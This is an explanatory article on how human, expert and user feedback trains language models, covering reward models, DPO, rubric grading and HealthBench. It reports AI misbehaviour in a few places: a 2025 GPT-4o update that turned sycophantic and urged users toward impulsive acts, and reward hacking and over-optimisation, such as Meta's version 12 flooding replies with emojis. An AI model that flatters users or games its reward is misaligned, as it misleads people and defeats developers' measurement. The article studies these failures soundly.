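# Expert and User Feedback in Training Frontier Language Models

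## What human feedback is and where it enters training

Human feedback is information from people about how a language model should answer. It can be an ideal reply that someone wrote, a judgment that one answer is better than another, a grade, or a customer's complaint. A language model is a program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then use human feedback and other signals to make it a useful assistant.

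Some of this feedback comes from paid raters, also called annotators, labellers or AI tutors, who write, compare or grade model answers. Crowd raters need no specialist knowledge, while expert raters are hired for their training or work experience in a field, such as physicians who grade medical answers. The rest comes from users of the product. Their feedback is explicit when they judge an answer on purpose, for instance by clicking a thumbs-down, and implicit when a developer infers a judgement from what they do next, such as sending an irritated correction.

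### From predicting text to answering a question

Development begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to complete text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model's output is close to random. Training then makes many slight adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until "right", "around" and "back" become more likely than other words. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the larger model in its V4 series on 33 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

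This stage produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, notes that a base model given a quiz question is likely to write another one, because quiz questions in its training text usually come in lists.

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes on a Saturday night that his chest has felt tight since the morning and his left arm aches, and asks whether he can wait to see his doctor on Monday. A base model might continue the message with more symptoms, as if it were a post on a health forum, or add a reply from a stranger who had the same thing and was fine. The training text also contained the right answer, which is to call an ambulance, but predicting text does not by itself favour that answer over the stranger's.

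Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are ideal answers to sample prompts. For ChatGPT, people or existing models write them, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A crowd rater who received the chest-pain message might write a warm, well-organised reply that recommends rest and an early appointment. A physician would more likely begin by saying to call an ambulance and discuss possible causes later. The model would learn to imitate either kind of reply, and with enough demonstrations of one kind, it would probably answer in the same way when asked about strokes or poisoning, even if no rater had seen those questions.

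In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt. The training system scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI draws the scores from several reward signals, which reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. When the reward comes from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot score every answer the model writes during training, so developers usually collect preference comparisons, in which a rater picks the best of two or more answers to the same prompt, and train a second model on those choices. This reward model can then score any new answer.

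For the man with the tight chest, the model may write one answer that discusses muscle strain, heartburn, anxiety and heart trouble before suggesting he see someone, and another that tells him in two sentences to call an ambulance. A crowd rater could reasonably find the long answer more thorough and considerate. A physician could mark it down for leaving the most important point, that he should get help, until the end. The man himself might click thumbs-up on the long answer because it calmed him, and a developer can use that click as a reward signal too. But of the three, only he could later report that the tightness was a heart attack.

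His message may also become training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, states that the company may train models on what people write in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs.

### InstructGPT and the original recipe

The sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning became standard through InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3 in 2022. Researchers had already used human feedback to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later to improve text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied human feedback to the full range of customer requests. The project's scale now looks modest, but its vocabulary and order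 of steps are still in use.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It used a screening test to choose people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text. It did not select for profession, so these were crowd raters, though carefully chosen ones. At first the contractors also had to write many of the prompts, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Later most prompts came from customers, and the contractors had to work out what each customer wanted from the wording alone. They skipped requests that were too unclear.

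Fine-tuning GPT-3 with human feedback took three steps. Contractors first wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained to predict their rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model was trained further on about 31,000 customer prompts, using scores from the reward model instead of human labels.

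Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. The contractors who judged the answers had also produced the training data, so some of this preference could have reflected the taste of one small team. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked a separate group, who had produced none of the data, and found about the same preferences. That group came from the same vendors, however, and the researchers cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

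The models that raters preferred were not always more accurate either. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which raters preferred to a model more than a hundred times its size, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

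### What automatic checks have taken over

Since then, developers have used programs for much of the scoring. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding, it can run the model's code against test cases. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek used such checks instead of a reward model in the initial stage of training DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model. DeepSeek returned to demonstrations and preferences in the final stages to improve the model's command of language.

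No program can check the reply to the man with the tight chest in this way. *DeepSeek-V4* makes the same distinction between tasks that are easy to verify, for which rule-based checks and test cases work, and other tasks, which have traditionally needed RLHF and extensive human annotation. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and had a single model learn from more than ten of them. For tasks that are hard to verify, it replaced the conventional reward model with the model under training, which grades answers using rubrics, weighted lists of criteria for a particular task. DeepSeek reports better performance this way with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". A year earlier, *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, described a similar approach that combines verifiable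 rewards with grades that the model gives its own open-ended work.

These systems still rely on human judgement, but they use less of it per answer and at a different point. Somebody has to decide what a good reply to a medical question contains before a model can grade by that standard. A model that grades its own medical advice may also repeat the error it made when writing it, and it takes a person with the relevant knowledge to notice. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) starts from the scarcity of such people in what it calls "fuzzy" domains, where experts can judge a model's work well but only for a small number of outputs.

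OpenAI also combines human and model-generated data. Its training summary for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, lists synthetic data from three earlier OpenAI models and data that "experienced professionals" helped create to represent real knowledge work. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI counts changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the improvements to the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend.

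### Training, evaluation and release

Developers can use human feedback to train a model, which changes its parameters, or to evaluate it, which measures what the model does without changing them. Feedback can also inform the release decision, when people at the company weigh the measurements, and sometimes their own impressions, to decide whether to make the model public. Public accounts of "human feedback" often don't distinguish these uses, partly because the same people may contribute to all of them.

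In its system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Preference selection ordinarily produces training data, while safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which a tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, are mainly ways of measuring a model. The large totals that companies publish may also include both kinds of work. More than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example answers to health questions for OpenAI, which says they helped define, measure and improve ChatGPT's responses. Because this work included measurement, the total can't be taken as a count of training examples.

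If a physician's score for the chest-pain answer is used only for evaluation, it does not change the model. HealthBench Professional, a test that OpenAI introduced in April 2026, evaluates models using conversations that physicians wrote and scores that physicians gave, according to Becker's, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Outsiders can also evaluate a product. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January, failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies. The figure describes the product in early 2026, and OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Such a result can improve later answers only if the developer acts on it, for instance by commissioning new demonstrations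 or changing a reward.

Evaluation also has to be kept separate from training, or a model may score well because it has already learned from the test. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split the prompts by customer, so that no customer whose requests appeared in the final test had contributed to the training set. They also changed the criteria, giving priority to helpfulness to the user when it conflicted with other aims during training, but having raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

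Release decisions draw on several kinds of evaluation. Anthropic tests snapshots of a model at various points during training, mostly in-house, and considers external evaluators' findings when deciding whether to launch. When it launched an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that customers with early access had run their own tests. In 2025, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed datasets, then hands-on sessions with experienced staff, then safety tests, and finally an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a model and compares the results. OpenAI compared users' thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

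OpenAI used feedback from users' clicks at two points in developing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward in training, then counted similar clicks in an A/B test. The users in the test liked the model, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed because the model had been trained in part on what the test measured. Some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update based on the users' response. The updated model was sycophantic. It told people what pleased them, and even fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April, three days after the update had reached all its users, and acknowledged that launching it had been the wrong decision.

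## How comparisons between answers become a training signal

Developers use a reward model to turn raters' choices between answers into scores for training the language model. The retrained model writes different answers, so developers then ask the raters to compare the new ones.

### Collecting the comparisons

The chip company NVIDIA has published more than 40,000 comparisons, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were made. The prompts came from two public collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. The team sampled them by topic, complexity and language, then had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. In longer conversations, raters judged only the last reply.

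Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked that neither response was valid. They could not choose a tie. Each person also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet to check claims but could not use language models. More than 6,400 people took part. Those judging science and mathematics questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging programming questions needed work experience as software engineers.

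The team then dropped any pair for which even one rater had marked both answers invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three verdicts closest to one another, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points on the scale. It averaged the three verdicts for each pair that was left, and left ties out of training. This filtering removes careless verdicts, but also some pairs on which careful raters disagreed.

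A company with its own product can take prompts from its users instead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta sampled live conversations, filtered out private and unsafe material, removed near-duplicates, and capped each character's share of the sample at 3%. It also discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score answers by those features. Meta's raters picked the more engaging reply in each pair. A reward model trained on their choices predicts what people find engaging, which may have little to do with accuracy.

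### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer, which produces a single number instead of the next word. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

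Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. For the same reason, scores on different prompts are not really comparable. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they tried to find difficult prompts by picking those with low average scores. Long conversations scored lower regardless of the quality of the reply, and role-play and romantic prompts appeared about four times too often. The team switched to picking prompts on which the scores of the model's answers varied widely.

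To fit the reward model, developers compute a loss for each comparison, which is high when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss, and the comparisons it got most wrong have the most influence on those adjustments. The same method works for rankings like the ones OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, because a ranking can be split into pairs. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The basic loss doesn't account for how strongly the rater preferred an answer, so Wang and colleagues used a scaled version that gives strong preferences more weight.

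Random rating mistakes make the fitted gap between two answers smaller than the true gap. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1, so that careful raters would choose A 73% of the time, but 20% of the labels are flipped at random. A is then recorded as the winner in 80% of the cases where the rater preferred A and 20% of the cases where the rater preferred B, which is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 64% of all cases. A 64% rate corresponds to a gap of only about 0.57, more than two fifths below the true gap. Even if every careful rater preferred A, A would be recorded as the winner only 80% of the time, which limits the fitted gap to about 1.39.

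A is still ahead because random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. More data can make up for them. In this example, it takes roughly three times as many comparisons to establish with the same confidence that A is better. More data does not help when the errors consistently favor one kind of answer. If raters tend to pick the longer answer when they are unsure, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and a larger dataset only reinforces this.

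An experiment at Meta fits this account. Three raters judged each pair of answers, and Nie and colleagues trained one reward model only on unanimous verdicts and another on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. On a test set of unanimous verdicts, both models agreed with the raters about 71% of the time, up from 67% before training. On a test set of single verdicts, neither improved by much more than a percentage point. Single verdicts were good enough for training but too noisy to measure the improvement it produced. The researchers caution that judging factual accuracy may require stricter agreement among raters than judging how engaging an answer is.

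### Training against the reward model

When developers train the language model against these scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual form:

training reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The fraction is the current model's probability of writing that answer divided by the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3 × β points. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

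The reward model can also be used to select new demonstrations, a method called rejection sampling. At Meta, a model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the best became an example for supervised fine-tuning if its score passed a threshold.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, needs no separate reward model. The developer supplies a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the language model learns from them directly. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but each answer's score is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. The loss therefore falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. OpenAI lets customers set β between 0 and 2, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its previous behaviour, and its guide recommends supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers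 first. (OpenAI is closing this fine-tuning service, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027.) DPO is simpler to run, but in its basic form the model learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, and gets no scores for the answers it writes as it changes. Meta used DPO for small, urgent fixes to safety and style, and relied on reinforcement learning to make the characters more engaging.

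### What raters need in order to judge well

The quality of the comparisons depends heavily on what the rater has to work with. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this at Skywork AI in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks. The same raters then checked three batches of existing comparisons, each under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of results.

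For the first batch, raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, and the average score rose by 0.4 points. For the second, they also saw notes generated by a language model, describing the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and the qualities a user would want, and giving a guideline for judging that pair. The score rose by 1.1 points. For the third, it rose by 3.2 points. Raters followed the full protocol for this batch, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run any code. They could also consult leading language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves.

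Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from bare comparisons may only reflect a difference between batches. The gain from the full protocol is too large to explain this way, although the test covered only the first of eight rounds of data collection. In a separate test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not raise the reward model's score above its starting point, and having language models check pairs without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

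A likely reason is that raters who cannot check a claim have to judge it by how plausible it sounds. If a guideline required the reply to the man with the tight chest to get him to emergency care first, even a crowd rater would probably choose the two-sentence answer over the long one. NVIDIA's ban on raters using language models keeps them from copying a model's judgment, but the Skywork result suggests the ban may also prevent some useful checks.

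### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which answer won and sometimes by how much, but not why. Suppose a man needs an ambulance, neither reply tells him to call one, and the rater picks the reply with the kinder tone. The reward model learns to score that reply higher, and the Bradley–Terry formula cannot mark both as dangerous. NVIDIA's "neither response is valid" option lets raters flag such pairs, but the team discards them, so the reward model learns nothing from them about what a valid reply would contain. The raters' written reasons might help, but the loss does not use them.

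The winning answer may be more accurate than the losing one, but also longer, more neatly formatted and more confident in tone. The reward model can use any of these differences to predict the rater's choice, and length is much easier to detect than accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that longer answers are over-represented among those raters choose, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew toward length.

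Wang and colleagues measured how style affects a reward model trained on their English comparisons, using a test that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and varies the style of each. When both answers were concise, the model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was verbose, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when it also had formatting such as headings and lists. For a second reward model, trained on comparisons in other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3% when the incorrect answer was verbose, so the size of the bias depends a good deal on the data.

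The English reward model nevertheless produced the better chatbot on MT-Bench, a common test. Training against it raised a Llama model's score from 8.29 to 9.24, compared with 8.81 for the multilingual reward model. But the grader was another language model, GPT-4 Turbo. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges also differ from people in how they treat length, so some of the lead may come from a preference shared by the reward model and the grader.

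Bharadwaj and colleagues also studied how a small bias in the data can grow. In 2,500 comparisons used to train several popular reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any, and the answer with structure, such as lists, 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, changing as little else as possible, and had people and reward models judge the pairs. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. They agreed with people most on structure, which people also liked, so a preference about style is not always an error.

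Correcting these biases is harder than finding them. When the team added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated flaw, average disagreement fell to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points, and disagreement over structure and sycophancy rose slightly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some of the best reward models now overcorrect and penalise verbose answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, suppressing one bias can redirect training towards another.

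A chat model can also develop unwanted patterns that the reward model didn't cause. Nie and colleagues at Meta removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Over-optimisation and repeated collection

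Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. At first, higher scores usually mean better answers. If training continues too long, the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This is called over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

This happens partly because the reward model learned from an earlier model's answers. As training changes the language model, it begins to write answers unlike any the raters saw, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. The obvious remedy is to have raters compare the new answers and then retrain the reward model.

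Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this process. They replaced the human raters with a large reward model, so they could compare the score that training was maximising with the large model's "true" score. In the first round, the true score eventually collapsed as the language model moved further from its starting point. Later rounds narrowed the gap between the two scores, but some over-optimisation remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was also safer, because an over-optimised model was hard to repair. The models were small, and the simulation left out rater fatigue and changes of mind, so the number of useful rounds may well differ in practice.

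Meta used this process at full scale for its chat characters, building 15 versions of the model in succession from January 2024. After releasing a version, it collected new conversations and comparisons, added them to the earlier data, retrained the reward models and trained the next chat model. After the public launch in July 2024, it ran a week-long A/B test of each new version against the current one.

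The reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched raters' choices 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the batches from October to December. When raters chatted with the characters instead of reading finished conversations, it matched their choices on the later batches about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In December, a reward model trained on all the data so far matched raters' choices 74.2% of the time on the newest batch of finished conversations. The chat model's new answers may not explain all of the decline, because users and topics may also have changed over those months.

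Using more recent prompts also helped. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. In a test with users, the copy trained on recent conversations did 10.6% better on engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters.

Version 12 went wrong despite all this. The reward model rated its replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual win rate of 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. When Meta released it to a test group, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and the replies were full of emojis. The team concluded that it had pushed the model too far towards replies that the reward model rated highly. It capped the win rate on user prompts at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large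 gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning. The cap rests largely on this one failure, but versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, and engagement rose again.

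## How experts write demonstrations and grading rubrics

A specialist can write a rubric that lists what any good answer to a prompt should contain. A grading model can then use the rubric to grade new answers, so the specialist does not have to compare answers again each time the model changes.

### What a specialist writes

For a single training example, a specialist may write a realistic task, an ideal answer, and a rubric that assigns points to each criterion based on its importance. Some specialists also correct a model's answers.

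The task needs enough detail for other specialists to judge the answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed physicians' grades from HealthBench, a test of health answers that OpenAI released in 2025. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians disagreed about an answer were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. A physician writing the task about the man with the tight chest would therefore include the man's age, when the tightness began and that his arm aches, unless the task tests whether the model asks. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a more complete task would not settle most disputes.

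Ideal answers have become harder to write because models have improved. In OpenAI's tests from September 2024, physicians could improve older models' answers by editing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians without such edits. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, which may explain some of the gap.

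Demonstrations can still be a useful first step. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model that first learned from 50,000 demonstrations, which raised its score on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the HealthBench test, from 23.0 to 30.5. Reinforcement learning with rubrics then added another 12.5 points. NAVER had another language model write both the demonstrations and the rubrics, so the experiment compares two ways of training but provides little evidence about what specialists would have contributed.

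### How a rubric becomes a score

HealthBench adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, including negative points for mistakes, and divides by the total of the positive points:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points

A short rubric for the man with the tight chest might look like this, with the verdicts for one possible answer:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
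| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +5 | Yes |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | +3 | No |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +2 | Yes |
| Says he can wait if the pain eases | −4 | Yes |

The answer scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. Without the advice about waiting, it would have scored 0.7. An answer that met only the negative criterion would score −0.4. HealthBench allows negative scores for individual answers, but limits the average over the whole test to between 0 and 1.

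The physician writes these four lines once. Each time the prompt comes up in training, the model can write a new batch of answers, and a grading model can check them all against the same lines. Other people can reuse the rubric too. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers submitted HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade 3,474 of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results, against the physicians' existing criteria.

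The main cost of a rubric is writing it. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive. Specialists have nevertheless written large sets in law and finance, including PRBench and ProfBench, without help from language models. XpertBench covers seven professional fields. Members of the public and language models can also write rubrics.

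### HealthBench

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Some were synthetic, and others came from people trying to make models fail. The conversations run over several turns in multiple languages, with users ranging from laypeople to healthcare workers.

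Physicians wrote most of the criteria for a single conversation each. Another 34 "consensus" criteria apply across many conversations, and at least two physicians validated their use. The rubrics for the conversations in *Does the Citation Matter?* had between 2 and 48 criteria each, with a median of 12. About 30% of the criteria described something an answer should avoid.

OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians to test whether a model could do the grading. Each verdict recorded whether an answer met one of the consensus criteria, and two physicians usually judged each case. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, and in 25.8% of cases about when to send someone to emergency care.

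OpenAI measured the grader's agreement with physicians by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is high when the grader marks as met most of the criteria that physicians did, and few others. Averaging the two scores prevents a grader from doing well by always choosing the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

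GPT-4.1 reached 0.709 as a grader. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another. Later results were similar. The study that graded AI Overviews repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a family of open medical models, reports 0.698 for a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians themselves.

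These tests covered only the 34 consensus criteria, while most of a HealthBench score comes from criteria written for a single conversation. Agreement on the consensus criteria may not extend to the conversation-specific ones. Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria and more lenient on the conversation-specific ones, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader scored them. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also found that scores depended on the grader. For every model, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than did a grader adjusted to match physicians.

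### Successors and current scores

Models improved quickly on HealthBench. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o3 59.8% and the reasoning version of GPT-5 67.2%. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-4o scored 0.0%, the lowest possible score, and GPT-5 scored 46.2%.

By November 2026, current models scored similarly on the full test. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, dropped the test after running it on eight models, from GPT-6 Astra to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. Their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points.

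*InclusionMed* kept *HealthBench Professional*, which contains 525 conversations with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians about patient care, documentation and medical research. *HealthBench Professional* reports that at least three physicians wrote and repeatedly reviewed each rubric over three phases. The ten best models in *InclusionMed* had a median score of 69.1 on communicating with patients, but only 53.0 on planning and carrying out treatment and 47.0 on medical calculations. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 on communication and 56.3 on calculations.

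Models also still score differently on HealthBench Hard, but the ranking is hard to interpret. NAVER's relatively small KMed-31B scored 51.5, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 42.3. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 scored higher, at 69.2 to KMed-31B's 59.2. NAVER graded the responses with GPT-5-mini and did not adjust these scores for length. Adjusting for length changes the order on HealthBench Hard.

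### Using rubrics as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. One pass through about 20,000 medical prompts produces some 320,000 answers, far more than a group of physicians could read. The team also trained a model on about 20,000 science prompts.

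Language models, rather than experts, wrote these rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using a reference answer to each prompt in place of expert guidance. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts. The reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending 150 and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial. It subtracts 1 for ignoring the risk of rapid correction. An answer that uses the patient's data correctly, works out 780 and recommends giving all of it would still earn 7 of the 22 available points, or 0.32 under HealthBench's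 scoring formula.

The researchers compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In separate scoring, the grader gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average:

reward = Σ(w × c) / Σw

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The researchers reworded pitfalls as things the answer avoids so that these could also have a positive weight, which was 0.9. In overall scoring, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which the training system converts to a number between 0 and 1.

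Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with the others the model wrote for the same prompt:

advantage = (answer's reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training then favours answers with a positive advantage.

Overall scoring with a rubric beat ratings from a grader without one, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also beat scoring each criterion separately. Rubrics specific to each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test, so the model may have learned some of that grader's preferences. GPQA-Diamond is less exposed to this problem because it has known answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

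A further experiment compared expert-written rubrics with other training signals. Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of the model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by experts | 20.4% |
| Overall rating without a rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
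| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitating expert answers worked worst, but a good reference answer helped in writing rubrics. A model given one could write rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own, and the score was four points lower when the model had none. The test also grades with rubrics, which favours this approach.

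### Rubrics from about 100 expert judgements

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard wanted to get more training out of a small amount of expert time. They present their method as a way to train models for financial services, but their experiment used Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge search questions. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to rewrite each question so that a search system would find passages containing the answer.

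Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions. They gave each one 0, 1 or 2 points based on whether the search found the answer, then explained the result using four criteria. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric for a grading model. The score is 35% for preserving the question's meaning, 25% for keeping important names and dates, 25% for being specific, and 15% for being a clean search query. Before training, the researchers checked the rubric against the experts' grades, although they also used examples from the same sample in the grading instructions.

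The rubric was meant to solve a problem with GRPO. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a group in which every answer passes or every answer fails gives the model no differences to learn from. If the model succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight answers per group, all eight fail in about 43% of groups (0.9⁸). A "dense" reward gives partial credit, so the model can still learn from a group of failed answers when some score higher than others.

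Only 6.5% of groups had any variation under the pass-or-fail reward. A finer score for the search results raised the share to 41.4%, and adding the expert rubric raised it to about 44%. Most of the increase therefore came from the search score, which is calculated automatically from known answers.

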